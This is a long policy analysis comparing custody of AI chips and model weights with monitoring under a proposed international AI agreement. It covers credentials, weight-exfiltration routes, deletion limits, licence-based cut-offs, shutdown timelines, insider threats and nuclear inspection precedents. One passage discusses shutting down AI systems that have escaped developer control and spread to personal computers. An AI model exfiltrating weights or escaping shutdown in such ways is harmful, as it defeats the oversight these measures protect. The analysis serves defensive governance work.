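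Custody also gives the custodian a great deal of power. A government that held most of a country's AI chips could deny them to its opponents or use them for surveillance. Scher and colleagues accept that central control of AI infrastructure could help an authoritarian government, but argue that an unrestrained race would be worse because it might leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. To reduce the risk of abuse, they suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several states.

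This reply compares custody with having no agreement, so it doesn't show that custody is safer than monitoring, which could also restrain the race while leaving the machines with many owners. The risk of abuse is greatest when the chips keep running, because the custodian could use them for its own projects. If the chips are sealed, rival inspectors could detect such use from the power meter. Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to cooperate to issue a licence, and states could apply the same rule to doors and power switches. But then any party whose consent was required could block a legitimate restart.

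Finally, if many chips are kept in a few places, attackers would need to hit fewer sites. Scher and colleagues see this partly as an advantage, because other states could more easily disable the chips of a government that broke the agreement, which might deter it from doing so. But it would also help terrorists, or a host government that wanted to retake the chips. The custodian could spread the chips over more sites to limit the damage from a single attack, but would then need more guards and inspectors.

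But consolidation might not make the concentration much worse. According to *The Closing Window*, relatively few large data centres already hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power, and under the MIRI draft most of these could stay where they are. The register would create a new risk, because anyone who stole it would have a list of targets. States could put the register in a classified agreement, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with the coordinates of their weapons sites for the START I nuclear treaty of 1991.

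## Can access credentials and model weights be held like hardware?

A chip can be in only one place, so if a custodian has locked it in a guarded hall, the former operator doesn't have it. Passwords, cryptographic keys and model weights are information, which someone can copy without changing the original or leaving any sign that a second copy exists. A custodian who receives a file can therefore never be sure it has the only copy. Custody of credentials and weights usually means controlled access at best, rather than the exclusive possession that is possible with chips. The custodian decides who may use the copies it knows about, on the machines it guards.

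### Four kinds of credential

| Credential | What the holder can do | How a custodian could take control |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator accounts | Start jobs, add users, read stored files | Close the old accounts and reinstall the software |
| Firmware signing keys | Change the built-in software of every chip of one type | Block all updates at the site, or require a second signature |
| Keys that decrypt weights | Turn an encrypted file into a working model | Encrypt the known copies again with a new key |
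| Operating licences | Run a chip for a limited amount of work | Take over the signing of new licences |

Administrator accounts are the easiest of these to replace, but access also spreads easily to people who aren't meant to have it. According to Fortune (2026), a handful of people in a private chat group reportedly got into Mythos, a model Anthropic considered too dangerous to release, on the day the company announced it. They got in partly because one of them worked for a contractor.

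Firmware signing keys are harder to hand over. A chip accepts new built-in software only if the manufacturer has signed it with a secret key. The same key may work for chips all over the world, so Nvidia could hardly give it to the custodian of one data centre. For a single site, it would be enough to block updates the custodian hasn't approved. A treaty between rivals would also have to settle who may sign updates for everyone.

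### Licences that run out

An operating licence, like those Petrie's built-in locks would require, is a credential for the chip itself. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which a meter tracks the chip's work. Each licence is tied to one chip, so it won't work on another, and has a sequence number, so the owner can't use it twice.

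Intel already does something similar with its On Demand scheme, which sells customers licences that unlock extra functions in its Xeon processors. But those customers have much less to gain from breaking the lock than a state that wants a forbidden model. Al Ramiah and colleagues think a firmware version for AI chips could arrive within a year, somewhat sooner than Scher and Thiergart expect. Both groups rate its resistance to tampering as low.

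The authority also has to decide how much work each licence allows. If a licence covered a full day, 10,000 H100s at their rated speed could perform about 8.5 × 10^23 FLOP on it, close to the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24. A cluster of 100,000 would need much shorter licences. If each lasted two hours, the authority would have to issue 1.2 million a day for that one site, so it would need to automate the process. The automated system would also need a way to check whether the chips were doing permitted work, because the meter only measures how much work they do.

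### Splitting a key

Two rivals could share control by splitting a key so that neither can use it alone. Suppose the key is 417. The United States receives a random number, 862, and China receives 555. The two shares add up to 1,417, and dropping the thousands digit gives the key. Either share alone is useless because every key from 000 to 999 remains equally likely. Real keys are far longer and can be split with the same arithmetic.

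This arrangement fails if one side loses its share or refuses to cooperate. A different method lets any two of three parties recover the key. It hides the key K in a straight line,

f(x) = K + ax,

where a is a random number and the arithmetic wraps around at a large prime number. The parties receive f(1), f(2) and f(3). Two points are enough to draw the line and read off K at x = 0, while a single point fits every possible K.

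Whoever reassembles a split key sees all of it and can keep a copy. For operating licences, two separate keys that are never combined would be better. The chip would run only if both governments had signed the licence. O'Gara and colleagues list licensing by several parties as a question for further research.

Each government would also have to trust the part of the chip that checks the signatures. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes a design, not yet built, that uses two security processors, one made by each bloc, and locks the device if their outputs differ. The part that compares the outputs would need a tamper-resistant case, and each bloc might build its own, one inside the other.

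### What revocation can't undo

To revoke access, a custodian closes accounts, ends open sessions, replaces keys and refuses to sign new licences. These steps can block future logins, but they can't take back what someone has already copied. Anyone who copied the encrypted weights and the old key can still decrypt that copy, even after the custodian has encrypted its own with a new key. A licence already issued also stays valid until the chip has used it up, unless the chip has another way to reject it.

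Revocation is even weaker if the old operator still has the machines. An operator with physical access to a server can often wipe it and install fresh software, or swap the storage drive for one set up with new accounts. Ordinary AI chips will then run whatever program they receive. Operating licences are meant to prevent this, but they work only if the chip can resist tampering by its owner. O'Gara and colleagues point out that chip security has mostly protected users from outsiders, whereas here the user may be the attacker.

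Guarding the building doesn't stop remote logins, so a custodian has to take control of the accounts as well as the building, preferably at the same time. If it closes the accounts first, the operator's engineers may have time to restore them.

### Why nobody can prove that a model is gone

If a developer admitted to having trained a dangerous model and agreed to delete it, inspectors could watch the staff erase every drive in the building. Even if the developer were completely honest, a rival state couldn't know whether another copy existed elsewhere. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett of MIRI calls the verifiable deletion of model weights "an unsolved problem".

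Ordinary training makes weights harder to take into custody. A large run spreads many copies of them over different chips and saves checkpoints, snapshots that let the developer resume after a fault. Many people may also have had access. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that data collection and training involve many teams, and recommends giving individuals access only when, and for as long as, they need it.

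A hidden copy of a model's weights could fit on a pocket-sized drive, since the leading open models take up about a terabyte. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites preliminary work suggesting that a thief could compress weights to roughly one bit per number. A terabyte of weights stored at eight bits per number would then shrink to 125 gigabytes, though the thief might need to retrain the model to repair damage from the compression.

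A copy of the weights would also be easy to use. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A state that gave up its training clusters but kept one drive holding the weights could therefore still run the model.

Cryptography doesn't solve this either. *ZK-APEX* (2025) presents a way to prove that someone has correctly removed the influence of certain data from a model, and that later answers come from the corrected version, but it doesn't cover physical deletion of the old weights. A custodian could use such a proof to check what a known machine is running, but not to rule out a copy of the old weights stored elsewhere. States may still want to delete models to lengthen breakout time, but they can't safely assume that the deletion was complete.

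### Weights that only certain chips can read

A custodian could try to make stray copies useless by tying the weights to particular chips:

1. The custodian stores the weights in encrypted form.
2. A chip sends a signed report of its identity and software.
3. If the report is acceptable, the custodian's computer sends the decryption key over a protected connection.
4. The weights become readable only inside the protected system, and anyone who copies the stored file gets meaningless data.

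The basic technology, confidential computing, was available on H100s from Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud by September 2025, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). H100s leave their main memory and the direct links between chips unprotected, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips encrypt both.

Confidential computing doesn't slow AI workloads much. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested an eight-chip server with and without it, and found that it slowed well-configured inference by about 1–3% and training by 10–13%. They work for Confidential.ai, a vendor, and they measured only speed, not whether the protection could withstand an attack.

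That second question matters more for custody. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for protecting AI labs against the most capable states, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) warn that the threat models for commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks, and note that Blackwell's memory isolation depends on the server's main processor. A cloud customer may accept these limits, but a custodian can't rely on the chips' protections if the former operator still has the machines and plenty of time.

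Encryption also does nothing about readable copies made before it began. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a stricter version called model locking, in which chips would encrypt the weights during training, before the weights left the chip. An oversight body, or several parties together, would hold the decryption keys. The developer could train and test the model but couldn't move it elsewhere without approval. Model locking would need new or modified chips, and they cite an estimate that the research would take one to five years. They concede that it wouldn't stop the developer from misusing the model inside the approved environment.

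### Making weights slow to steal

Weights are much larger than most of the text a model produces, so a custodian can limit how fast data leaves the building and still let the model serve users. At 0.25 megabits per second, a one-terabyte model would take about a year to copy out, and the compressed version from the earlier example would still take about six weeks. At about two bytes per token, the same connection could carry some 15,000 tokens per second, enough for a few hundred conversations at once.

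A large public service needs to send out far more data. In the worst case that Cankaya and colleagues consider, with 200,000 busy chips, the answers would take up 6.4 gigabits per second. An operator who could replace the answers with pieces of the weights would get a terabyte out in about 21 minutes. Someone would therefore also have to check the content of the answers, for example by recomputing a sample. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends combining such checks with limits on outgoing data, and allowing a message out only in reply to a request from outside.

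Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had introduced preliminary limits on outgoing data and that two people had to authorise access to model weights. It designed these measures mainly to protect against sophisticated non-state attackers, and expected to tighten the data limits over time.

Thiergart and colleagues go further and would keep weights in isolated "enclaves", each in a single building, where chips run only signed code and a physical device limits outgoing data. Larger amounts of data would have to be moved on encrypted drives, which could make it impractical to train one model across several sites. Their task force wants labs to be able to reach this level of security by 2028 or 2029.

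However, the standard is meant to help developers protect their own weights. A custodian also has to keep the weights from the developer, whose engineers designed the system and may already have a copy. Scher and Thiergart estimate that it would take one to five years to achieve security good enough to confine weights to the data centre that trained them. They say this would have to include protection against insiders from the country running the site, for instance through international cooperation on security.

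### Escrow and its limits

In escrow, a third party holds something valuable and releases it only under agreed conditions. A pilot by Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and OpenMined came close to this. They put a model and a set of biology questions into a secure enclave, which hid the weights from the institute and the questions from Anthropic. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that the test took less than two hours after setup. Anthropic and the institute shared control over the copy in the enclave, but the trial was designed to test a model and did not require Anthropic to give up its other copies.

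*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a joint international project that could give members access to its models or securely transfer the weights to licensed organisations. It compares this to US President Eisenhower's idea of an international bank for nuclear material. The comparison is less helpful for models that already exist, because a state that deposits a model may keep a copy, which it cannot do with uranium. The arrangement makes more sense if the joint project trains the model itself and never gives any member a readable copy.

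Scher and Thiergart also describe "cryptographic escrow", which stores evidence rather than the model. A developer encrypts its records and commits to them, then reveals parts later as trust grows or talks advance. It can't change the records after committing to them, but it can omit a copy of the weights from the start.

### Logs from the start of training

A custodian that can't find every copy afterwards could try to track each one from the beginning. A complete log would list each checkpoint, where the system stored it, who opened it and when someone erased it.

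Researchers have built parts of such a log for other purposes. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) presents records that let a developer replay a language model's training exactly, for instance to remove someone's data. The records include hashes, but these prove little if the same person controls both the file and the record. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of ways to verify that a model has forgotten data, describes a similar problem in which owners with full access to their training logs can alter individual steps without retraining the model.

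The custodian would therefore have to receive the hashes during training, as the verifier does with Cankaya's network taps. Some methods also store the full weights at every step, which the custodian should avoid. For a one-terabyte model trained for 100,000 steps, the stored weights would fill 100 petabytes. The hard drives might cost only about €1.8 million at the prices Cankaya and colleagues use, but the log would contain 100,000 more sets of weights that somebody could steal.

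Even a perfect log wouldn't be conclusive because, as Barnett warns, someone might extract weights through side channels, such as the electrical signals a chip gives off while it works. The developer would find this easier than an outsider would, because it has the hardware and knows what to look for.

| Measure | State in late 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person approval for access to weights | In use at Anthropic | Two people can collude |
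| Limits on outgoing data | Early version in use at Anthropic | Busy services need fast connections |
| Encryption tied to chips | On sale | Physical attacks and earlier copies |
| Model in a jointly controlled enclave | Tried with Anthropic | The owner can keep another copy |
| Operating licences | Sold for some Intel processors; a proposal for AI chips | Tampering by the chip's owner |
| Model locking | Proposal | Misuse inside the approved environment |
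| Enclaves that resist top state attackers | Draft standard | Nobody has shown that a lab can meet it |
| Full log of every copy | Research tools cover parts of it | Side channels and unlogged copies |

### Before and after a dangerous model exists

Custody of weights works best if it begins before training, when there is nothing to steal and the custodian can choose the building, install limits on outgoing data and decide who will hold the keys. The custodian can also refuse to let the run start. Barnett prefers refusal, because preventing a dangerous model is much easier than containing one.

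After training, the custodian has to account for every copy of the weights anyone might have made, including copies made before the custodian arrived. It can reduce the risk by securing the known copies and watching the developer's chips for signs of others, but a rival state would have to accept that some copies may be outside custody. These measures therefore work better for a government that wants to limit theft from a cooperative company than for an agreement that depends on proof that no other copies exist.

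Published weights cannot be taken into custody. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, there is no list of owners and no key to revoke. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) compares open weights to encryption software rather than to the centrifuges that enrich uranium, and concludes that governance should shift towards hardware. Locking up one developer's best model may not help for long either. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimates that Chinese and open-weight models trail the frontier by about eight months, so a similar model could be published within a year unless training elsewhere stopped too.

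Control of chips remains the fallback because even a perfect copy of the weights is useless without hardware to run it. But controlling chips is a weaker defence against inference than against training. The 16 H100s that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored have 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 1.28 terabytes in total, so a one-terabyte model would just fit. A violator with 10,000 chips could run 625 such groups. Holding the large clusters would sharply limit automated AI research that needs many copies working at once. It would help much less if a single copy could do serious harm. In that case, Barnett argues, governments would have to find and monitor even the small clusters, which may be prohibitively difficult.

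## How quickly can each approach stop a violation?

Watching or guarding the chips prevents harm only if someone can stop a forbidden job in time. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, draws on the history of nuclear arms control and warns that detection comes too late once a developer has finished and copied a model. A fast alarm is therefore not enough if the authorities need a week to act.

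### From signal to shutdown

The delay has five parts:

1. A signal appears, such as a jump in power use, a missing record or a tip from an employee.
2. Someone interprets the signal and judges whether it has an innocent cause.
3. Inspectors confirm the finding, or other evidence does.
4. An authority decides what to do.
5. The machines stop.

Research has concentrated on the early steps in stopping a violation. Koopmanschap and Barten's work, for instance, does not go beyond detection. Baker and colleagues list ambiguous findings, attribution and enforcement as separate challenges. Attribution can delay a decision because a government would treat a company that broke the rules on its own differently from a rival state that ordered the violation.

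How much proof to demand before acting is a political choice, and gathering more proof usually takes longer. In early 1963, American and Soviet negotiators were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests, but instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, and Daley points out that neither came from a technical expert. The treaty the two countries signed later that year didn't ban underground tests.

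### The same violation under three arrangements

Suppose a foreign data centre reports its power use and network traffic once a day, and a forbidden training run begins just after the latest report. The first sign arrives 24 hours later, and an analyst needs another eight hours to rule out ordinary causes. Under the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, a state could then request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The host state would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. If they confirm the run, the authorities might need 12 hours to agree on an order. The operator might then take 90 minutes to obey, the deadline in the American order to Anthropic in June.

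That adds up to about 70 hours. Most of these durations are assumptions, and the total is optimistic because it leaves out the time needed to approve the inspection. Approval requires consensus in the agreement's governing council, which would at first consist of only the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. The draft also caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in any one country. While the inspectors wait for access, officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site. These searches could catch someone carrying a drive out, but they wouldn't stop the chips from computing.

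A regulator that supervises its own country's companies could be much faster. If the law allowed it, the regulator could order a temporary pause on suspicion and look for proof afterwards.

Inspectors already in the building don't have to wait for access. They can see an alarm as it happens, read the logs and go to the racks. The MIRI draft also makes their judgement easier, because any training run above 10^22 FLOP is illegal without their written approval, whatever its purpose. If an approved run starts to show worrying abilities, the technical body can order a pause for that run or a whole class of runs, though any member of the council can veto its decisions. If the operator cooperates, shutdown might take four hours from the alarm. If the operator's staff refuse to stop the run, it continues until someone else shuts it down.

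Custody can expose a violation before any forbidden computing starts. If the chips are sealed and unpowered, the violator must first get past the guards, restore the power, regain access to the machines and load the job. A broken seal or a rising power reading raises the alarm at the beginning of this process, and neither has many innocent explanations. If regaining control takes two days, the custodian has those two days plus the length of the run to respond. Removing essential parts would add the time needed to replace them.

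A custodian that keeps the chips running for other users has no head start on a violator, who may only have to submit a disguised job. The custodian can still cut the power without waiting for anyone to obey an order.

### How long a forbidden run takes

Whether 70 hours is fast enough depends on the size of the cluster. Assume that each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second, about the rated speed of an H100, and that the violator achieves 40% of this. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft, then takes

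10^24 / (0.4 × 10^15 × number of chips) seconds.

The table compares this with three ways of checking. Monthly inspections are 30 days apart, and the run starts at a random time between two of them.

| Chips | Length of the run | Chance of a monthly inspection during the run | Share finished after 24 hours, when a daily report has arrived | Share finished after one hour, with an automatic cut-off |
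|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 290 days | Certain | 0.3% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 96% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 10% | 35% | 1.4% |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 1% | Complete | 14% |

Monthly inspections are frequent enough to interrupt a run on 100 chips, since at least nine would take place during it. With 1,000 chips, a violator who knew the dates could start just after one visit and finish the day before the next. Surprise visits would prevent the violator from timing the run this way. On larger clusters, monthly visits can still find evidence afterwards, but they will rarely interrupt a run.

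Daily reports followed by the 70-hour process would stop a run on 1,000 chips when it was about 10% complete. On 10,000 chips, the order would take effect just as the run finished. On 100,000 chips, the run would have finished more than two and a half days earlier. Inspectors who needed four hours would stop the run on 10,000 chips when it was 6% complete and the run on 100,000 chips when it was 58% complete.

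These figures are fairly generous estimates of how long the authorities would have to respond. With the more efficient settings that Scher and colleagues assume, the 7-hour run would take less than three hours. A higher limit would give the authorities far more time. The ban in *A Narrow Path* starts at 10^27 FLOP, and a run of that size would take 100,000 chips 290 days. An agreement with that limit could rely on monthly inspections of known sites, while enforcing the MIRI draft requires a response within hours at the largest ones.

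Stopping a run also doesn't erase the work already done. If the authorities interrupt a run at 58%, the operator may still have a checkpoint of the partly trained model. With 1,000 hidden chips, the operator could finish the remaining 42% in about 12 days. The authorities therefore have to secure the saved weights as well as switch off the machines.

### Automatic cut-off

A run that takes only a few hours leaves people little time to decide on a response, so several proposals would stop the chips automatically. One option is a switch in the data centre that cuts the power when a detector raises an alarm. Barnett and colleagues think data-centre kill-switches face no technological hurdles. They rate controls built into the chips as much less ready, in the category for ideas without a working prototype.

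The other option is a licence that expires. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest renewing licences automatically in normal times and refusing renewal when the risk is high. A chip that needs a current licence to run will stop when the licence expires, even if nobody can reach the chip.

A chip whose licence isn't renewed will keep running until it has used up its current allowance. Petrie recommends licences that last long enough, for example several days, for operators to restore a broken connection without interrupting legitimate work. That is safe for 1,000 chips, because in three days they could do only a tenth of the computation the MIRI draft allows. A large cluster would need much shorter licences or a separate off switch.

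### When the alarm is false

With an automatic cut-off, a false alarm causes an outage. At the assumed price of $3 per H100-hour, a site with 100,000 chips earns $300,000 an hour. If a detector raised three false alarms a day and each one shut the site for an hour, the owner would lose $900,000 a day, an eighth of its income. Customers would lose service, and interrupted jobs would have to restart from their last checkpoint.

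The detector could wait for more evidence, for example by combining a whole day's readings as Kimpson and colleagues did. But a violator with 100,000 chips would finish the 7-hour run in that time. For the largest clusters, the authorities have to choose between accepting more outages and risking responding too late.

A milder automatic response would make this choice easier. O'Gara and colleagues note that a chip without a valid licence could run at reduced capacity instead of shutting down. At a tenth of its normal speed, the 7-hour run would take about three days, which would give inspectors time to investigate while the most important services kept running. The MIRI draft would also let the technical body slow the connections between chips, so an automatic system could slow training during an alarm and leave a chatbot service running.

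A cut-off system can also fail or come under attack. According to Petrie, someone who destroyed every copy of the keys that sign licences would permanently disable the chips, so the authority should keep encrypted backups in several places. If the connection to the authority failed for longer than the licences lasted, operators might have to send licence requests by satellite or carry them on storage devices.

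Between rival states, a false alarm could do more harm than the loss of a day's income if one side concluded that the other had broken the agreement. Daley recommends graduated consequences, starting with measures such as stricter inspections or the suspension of market access. The chips could then stop within minutes while the governments took longer to decide who was to blame.

### Violations that do harm from the start

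The harm from a training run comes after it finishes, but an AI system carrying out a cyberattack does harm for as long as it runs. Barnett and colleagues discuss emergency shutdowns for such systems, including ones that have escaped their developer's control. The authorities must first find the hardware, for example by tracing internet addresses. If the system is running in a few known data centres, a custodian who can shut down the hardware directly could stop it faster than a regulator could issue an order.

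If copies have spread to personal computers, neither approach can stop the violation quickly. Barnett and colleagues mention cutting off parts of the electricity grid or disabling electronics with an electromagnetic pulse as ideas for research. They also suggest slowing the spread with identity checks at cloud companies and online banks, and limiting the damage by adding safety stops to stock markets and power grids.

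### Gan's model of a pause between rivals

A single run may take hours, but overtaking a rival country takes many runs and a lot of research. A state that fails to detect one run may still have months to respond to the programme behind it. Gan's model of a pause, in which computing capacity doubles every six months, estimates this longer response time.

The model has a leader and a follower that is six months behind. Both agree to stop improving their AI systems, and then the follower secretly resumes. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, Gan's term for picking up ideas from the leader. At first, diffusion accounts for 81% of its progress, but there is less to copy as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up.

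The leader keeps its lead if

detection delay + response delay < catch-up time,

unless the pause is due to end sooner anyway. "Response" here means that the leader restarts its own development, so the model doesn't cover an order or a switch that stops the follower's chips. The same inequality would apply to those, with the response delay measured up to the moment when the chips stop.

The catch-up time shrinks during the pause because a follower that starts cheating later has more chips to cheat with. A follower that starts a year into the pause needs only 8.6 months to catch up. Detecting a violation ten months after it begins would be soon enough if it began at the start of the pause, but too late if it began a year in.

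Gan then asks how much monitoring would make cheating unattractive. Monitoring produces true findings at an average rate of m per month, so the chance of catching a cheat within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). Each country gets 2.5 points from a pause that both sides respect, 3.2 from a secret advance that its rival doesn't answer in time, and 1 from an open race. A cheat who is caught in time ends up in the open race. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

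m ≥ ln((3.2 − 1) / (2.5 − 1)) / w ≈ 0.383 / w.

Halving the window doubles the monitoring needed. But monitoring that produces m findings per month takes 27m points from each country, and neither will give up more than the 1.5 points it gains by avoiding the race, so m can't exceed 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Monitoring can be both sufficient and acceptable to the two countries only if the window is at least 6.9 months, which Gan calls the critical window. The follower's catch-up time falls below this after 18.9 months.

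| Months into the pause | Catch-up time in months | Findings per month needed | Findings per month both will pay for | Can the pause continue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.056 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 0.056 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 0.056 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.056 | No |

These results assume that the leader can respond immediately. A one-month delay moves the limit from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and a two-month delay moves it to month 10.9, so each month spent confirming and deciding shortens the agreement by about four months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling the cost would prevent it from starting.

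The dates are illustrations rather than forecasts. Gan chose the points and the monitoring cost without evidence about how real governments value these outcomes, and took the six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The result also depends heavily on how similar the rivals are. A follower that is six months behind, has as much computing power as the leader and learns nothing from it catches up in 4.4 months. At the baseline monitoring cost, no agreement with such a rival could work.

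The model also treats being overtaken as decisive. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still reaches the final milestone first after restarting. The model therefore fits only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. It also leaves out false findings, which could lead a country to restart the race by mistake.

Deterrence in this model is also weaker than it sounds. At the start of the pause, the required monitoring would have only a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time. That is enough to discourage a government that weighs the odds as Gan assumes, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. Cutting its chance of success to 5% would require 0.25 findings per month, about four and a half times the rate both countries would pay for. A country that fears a single successful breakout more than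 it minds the cost of inspections would want far more monitoring than the model's minimum.

### If computing capacity stopped growing

The window shrinks because the stock of chips grows, so custody might help if it also stopped this growth. Gan doesn't report such a case. In the closest one, the follower's research capacity grows half as fast, which lengthens its initial catch-up time from 12 to 13.3 months. When computing capacity doubles every three months instead of six, the limit moves from month 18.9 to 10.9.

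The result for zero growth is therefore an inference from Gan's equations. With the other inputs unchanged, the follower's catch-up time is about 15 months, however long the pause has lasted. That is well above the critical window, so shrinking catch-up time would no longer end the agreement. This assumes that nobody adds chips in secret, and it leaves out the losses from going without new ones. If those losses made the pause less attractive, the critical window would be longer.

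Stopping growth in the number of chips doesn't require custody, however. The MIRI draft would let the governing council limit how many AI chips are made each year, so that no country could build up a stock and then leave the agreement. Barnett and colleagues describe a moratorium on producing new AI chips, which they think rival states could easily verify for themselves. Operators could keep their existing machines under either rule, while monitors watch how the machines are used.

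Unlike a production limit, sealing the existing chips would force the follower to recover its chips before starting secret research, adding weeks or months to the catch-up time. Breaking into a guarded hall secretly would also be hard, so the detection delay might shrink from months to minutes.

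## What can insiders and the host state do against each approach?

How well each approach holds up depends on who is working against it. An outsider would struggle to break into a guarded data hall unnoticed, but people who work there may not need to break in, and the host state can openly send in soldiers.

### Who could help a violation

| Actor | What monitoring leaves them able to do | What custody leaves them able to do |
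|---|---|---|
| An employee of the operator | Start jobs and influence the records that the verifier sees | Nothing alone on the guarded machines, but may still have a copy of the weights |
| An inspector or guard | Ignore a warning or pass on secrets | Also let someone in or help restart the chips |
| The operator's management | Get several departments to tell the same false story | Go to court, lobby for the chips' return, or leave some off the list |
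| The host state | Make companies and staff help to hide a violation, or obstruct inspectors | Take the site by force |

A single employee is the easiest of these to contain, though foreign governments may try to recruit one. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned in 2025 that "well-placed or blackmailed insiders" could sabotage a rival's AI project, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Former Google CEO suggests building data centers in remote locations*. AI companies were poorly prepared for this. Former insiders cited in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* blamed weak controls at many labs on a culture that put speed ahead of security.

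Custody shifts much of the risk to the custodian's own staff, because a corrupt guard with the keys can help start a violation, whereas a corrupt inspector can keep quiet about one. Inspectors can also be influenced by pay without being bribed. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari note in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) that inspectors of nuclear and chemical sites earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspector who hopes to work for the operator therefore has a reason to be lenient. Guarding switched-off chips takes much less expertise than inspection, so a custodian could hire from a wider pool.

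Honest inspectors can also be fooled. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team at the AI Futures Project wrote Plan A, worries that a company could convince a few government auditors that dangerous training was harmless safety research. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he says it might take an expert to see the difference. This could happen whenever the chips are running, no matter who holds them.

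Managers can do more to evade controls than a single employee can, because they can coordinate people and records. But they need many others to keep the secret, and their own government can prosecute them. Custody takes away their technical means of evasion, except for anything they hid beforehand, and leaves them mostly with lawyers and political influence.

The host state is the hardest to resist because it can put pressure on everyone else in the table and controls the police, the visas and usually the power grid. Technical monitoring offers only limited protection against this. The design in *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* doesn't cover a government that works with its companies to build sites the verifier doesn't know about. The paper treats that as more of a political problem.

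### Quiet cheating and open seizure

A host state that deceives a monitor gets the prohibited model and keeps the benefits of the agreement, including its rival's restraint. If the chips are sealed and under foreign guard, the state has to remove the guards before it can use them, and the rival will probably hear about it within minutes. But the guards can't hold the building for long against the host state's army.

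Custody therefore turns a hidden violation into an open one. Whether this helps depends on what other states do next. The chance that a violator faces an effective response is

d × r,

where d is the chance that others find out in time and r is the chance that they act effectively once they know. Suppose that monitoring would reveal 60% of violations in time and other states would act on half of those. The violator then faces a 30% chance of a response. Custody might raise d to nearly 100%, which would bring the total to about 50%. If nobody is willing to act, the total is zero under both approaches.

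Custody may also raise r, because a government that has just expelled foreign guards can't blame a faulty sensor. But there may be less time to respond, since a large cluster might finish the forbidden training run within hours of the power coming back on.

### North Korea, 2002

North Korea made an open break of this kind with nuclear inspectors in 2002. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, it had frozen its reactor and plutonium plant at Yongbyon, and the IAEA monitored both with seals and cameras. The IAEA reported that North Korea began cutting the seals and interfering with the cameras on 22 December. On 27 December North Korea told the inspectors to leave, and the last of them left on 31 December, nine days after the cutting began.

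The site held about 8,000 spent fuel rods with enough plutonium for several bombs. After the inspectors left, the IAEA could no longer verify that none of the plutonium was going into weapons.

Other states had nearly four years of clear warning that North Korea had broken with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but they failed to prevent it from getting the bomb. North Korea announced its withdrawal on 10 January 2003, and the IAEA's board referred the case to the UN Security Council on 12 February. The Council first imposed sanctions over the nuclear programme in October 2006, days after North Korea's first nuclear test.

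### Iran, 2022

In 2022 Iran greatly reduced what inspectors could see without expelling them. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, the IAEA had extra cameras in places such as workshops making parts for uranium centrifuges. In February 2021 Iran stopped giving the agency the recordings, though the cameras kept running. On 8 June 2022 the IAEA's board criticised Iran for not explaining traces of uranium at undeclared sites. The next day the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, announced that Iran was removing 27 cameras. About 40 others stayed in place under an older agreement, and inspectors could still measure the uranium at declared plants.

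The IAEA later reported that it had lost "continuity of knowledge" about Iran's production and stock of centrifuges and could not restore it. Putting the cameras back would have shown what the workshops made from then on, but not how many centrifuges they had made while the cameras were gone.

If AI chips went unguarded for a month, inspectors might return, count the chips and find none missing. But they couldn't know what the chips had computed during that month, or how many copies of any resulting model existed.

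The other states again took years to act. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and UN sanctions returned that September. Both were responses to the nuclear programme as a whole, so they provide little evidence of the penalty for removing cameras.

Neither case fully tests custody, because the two governments owned and controlled the plants throughout, and the IAEA's seals and cameras could only record a break. In the terms used for AI chips, Yongbyon was closer to verified shutdown. A custodian's guards might make a government hesitate, since removing them by force could mean killing foreigners. But the main difference is time, because North Korea still had to extract the plutonium and build a bomb, whereas a sealed data centre might be running again within days unless the custodian had removed or disabled essential parts.

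### Two guards from two countries

Requiring two people for every important act is the usual protection against a single corrupt guard. If one guard in 100 would take a bribe, and the guards' decisions are independent, both guards in a random pair would be corrupt once in 10,000 times. That calculation fails if the two have the same employer, because their government could order both to break the rules. Pairing guards from rival states reduces this risk, since neither government can give orders to the other's staff.

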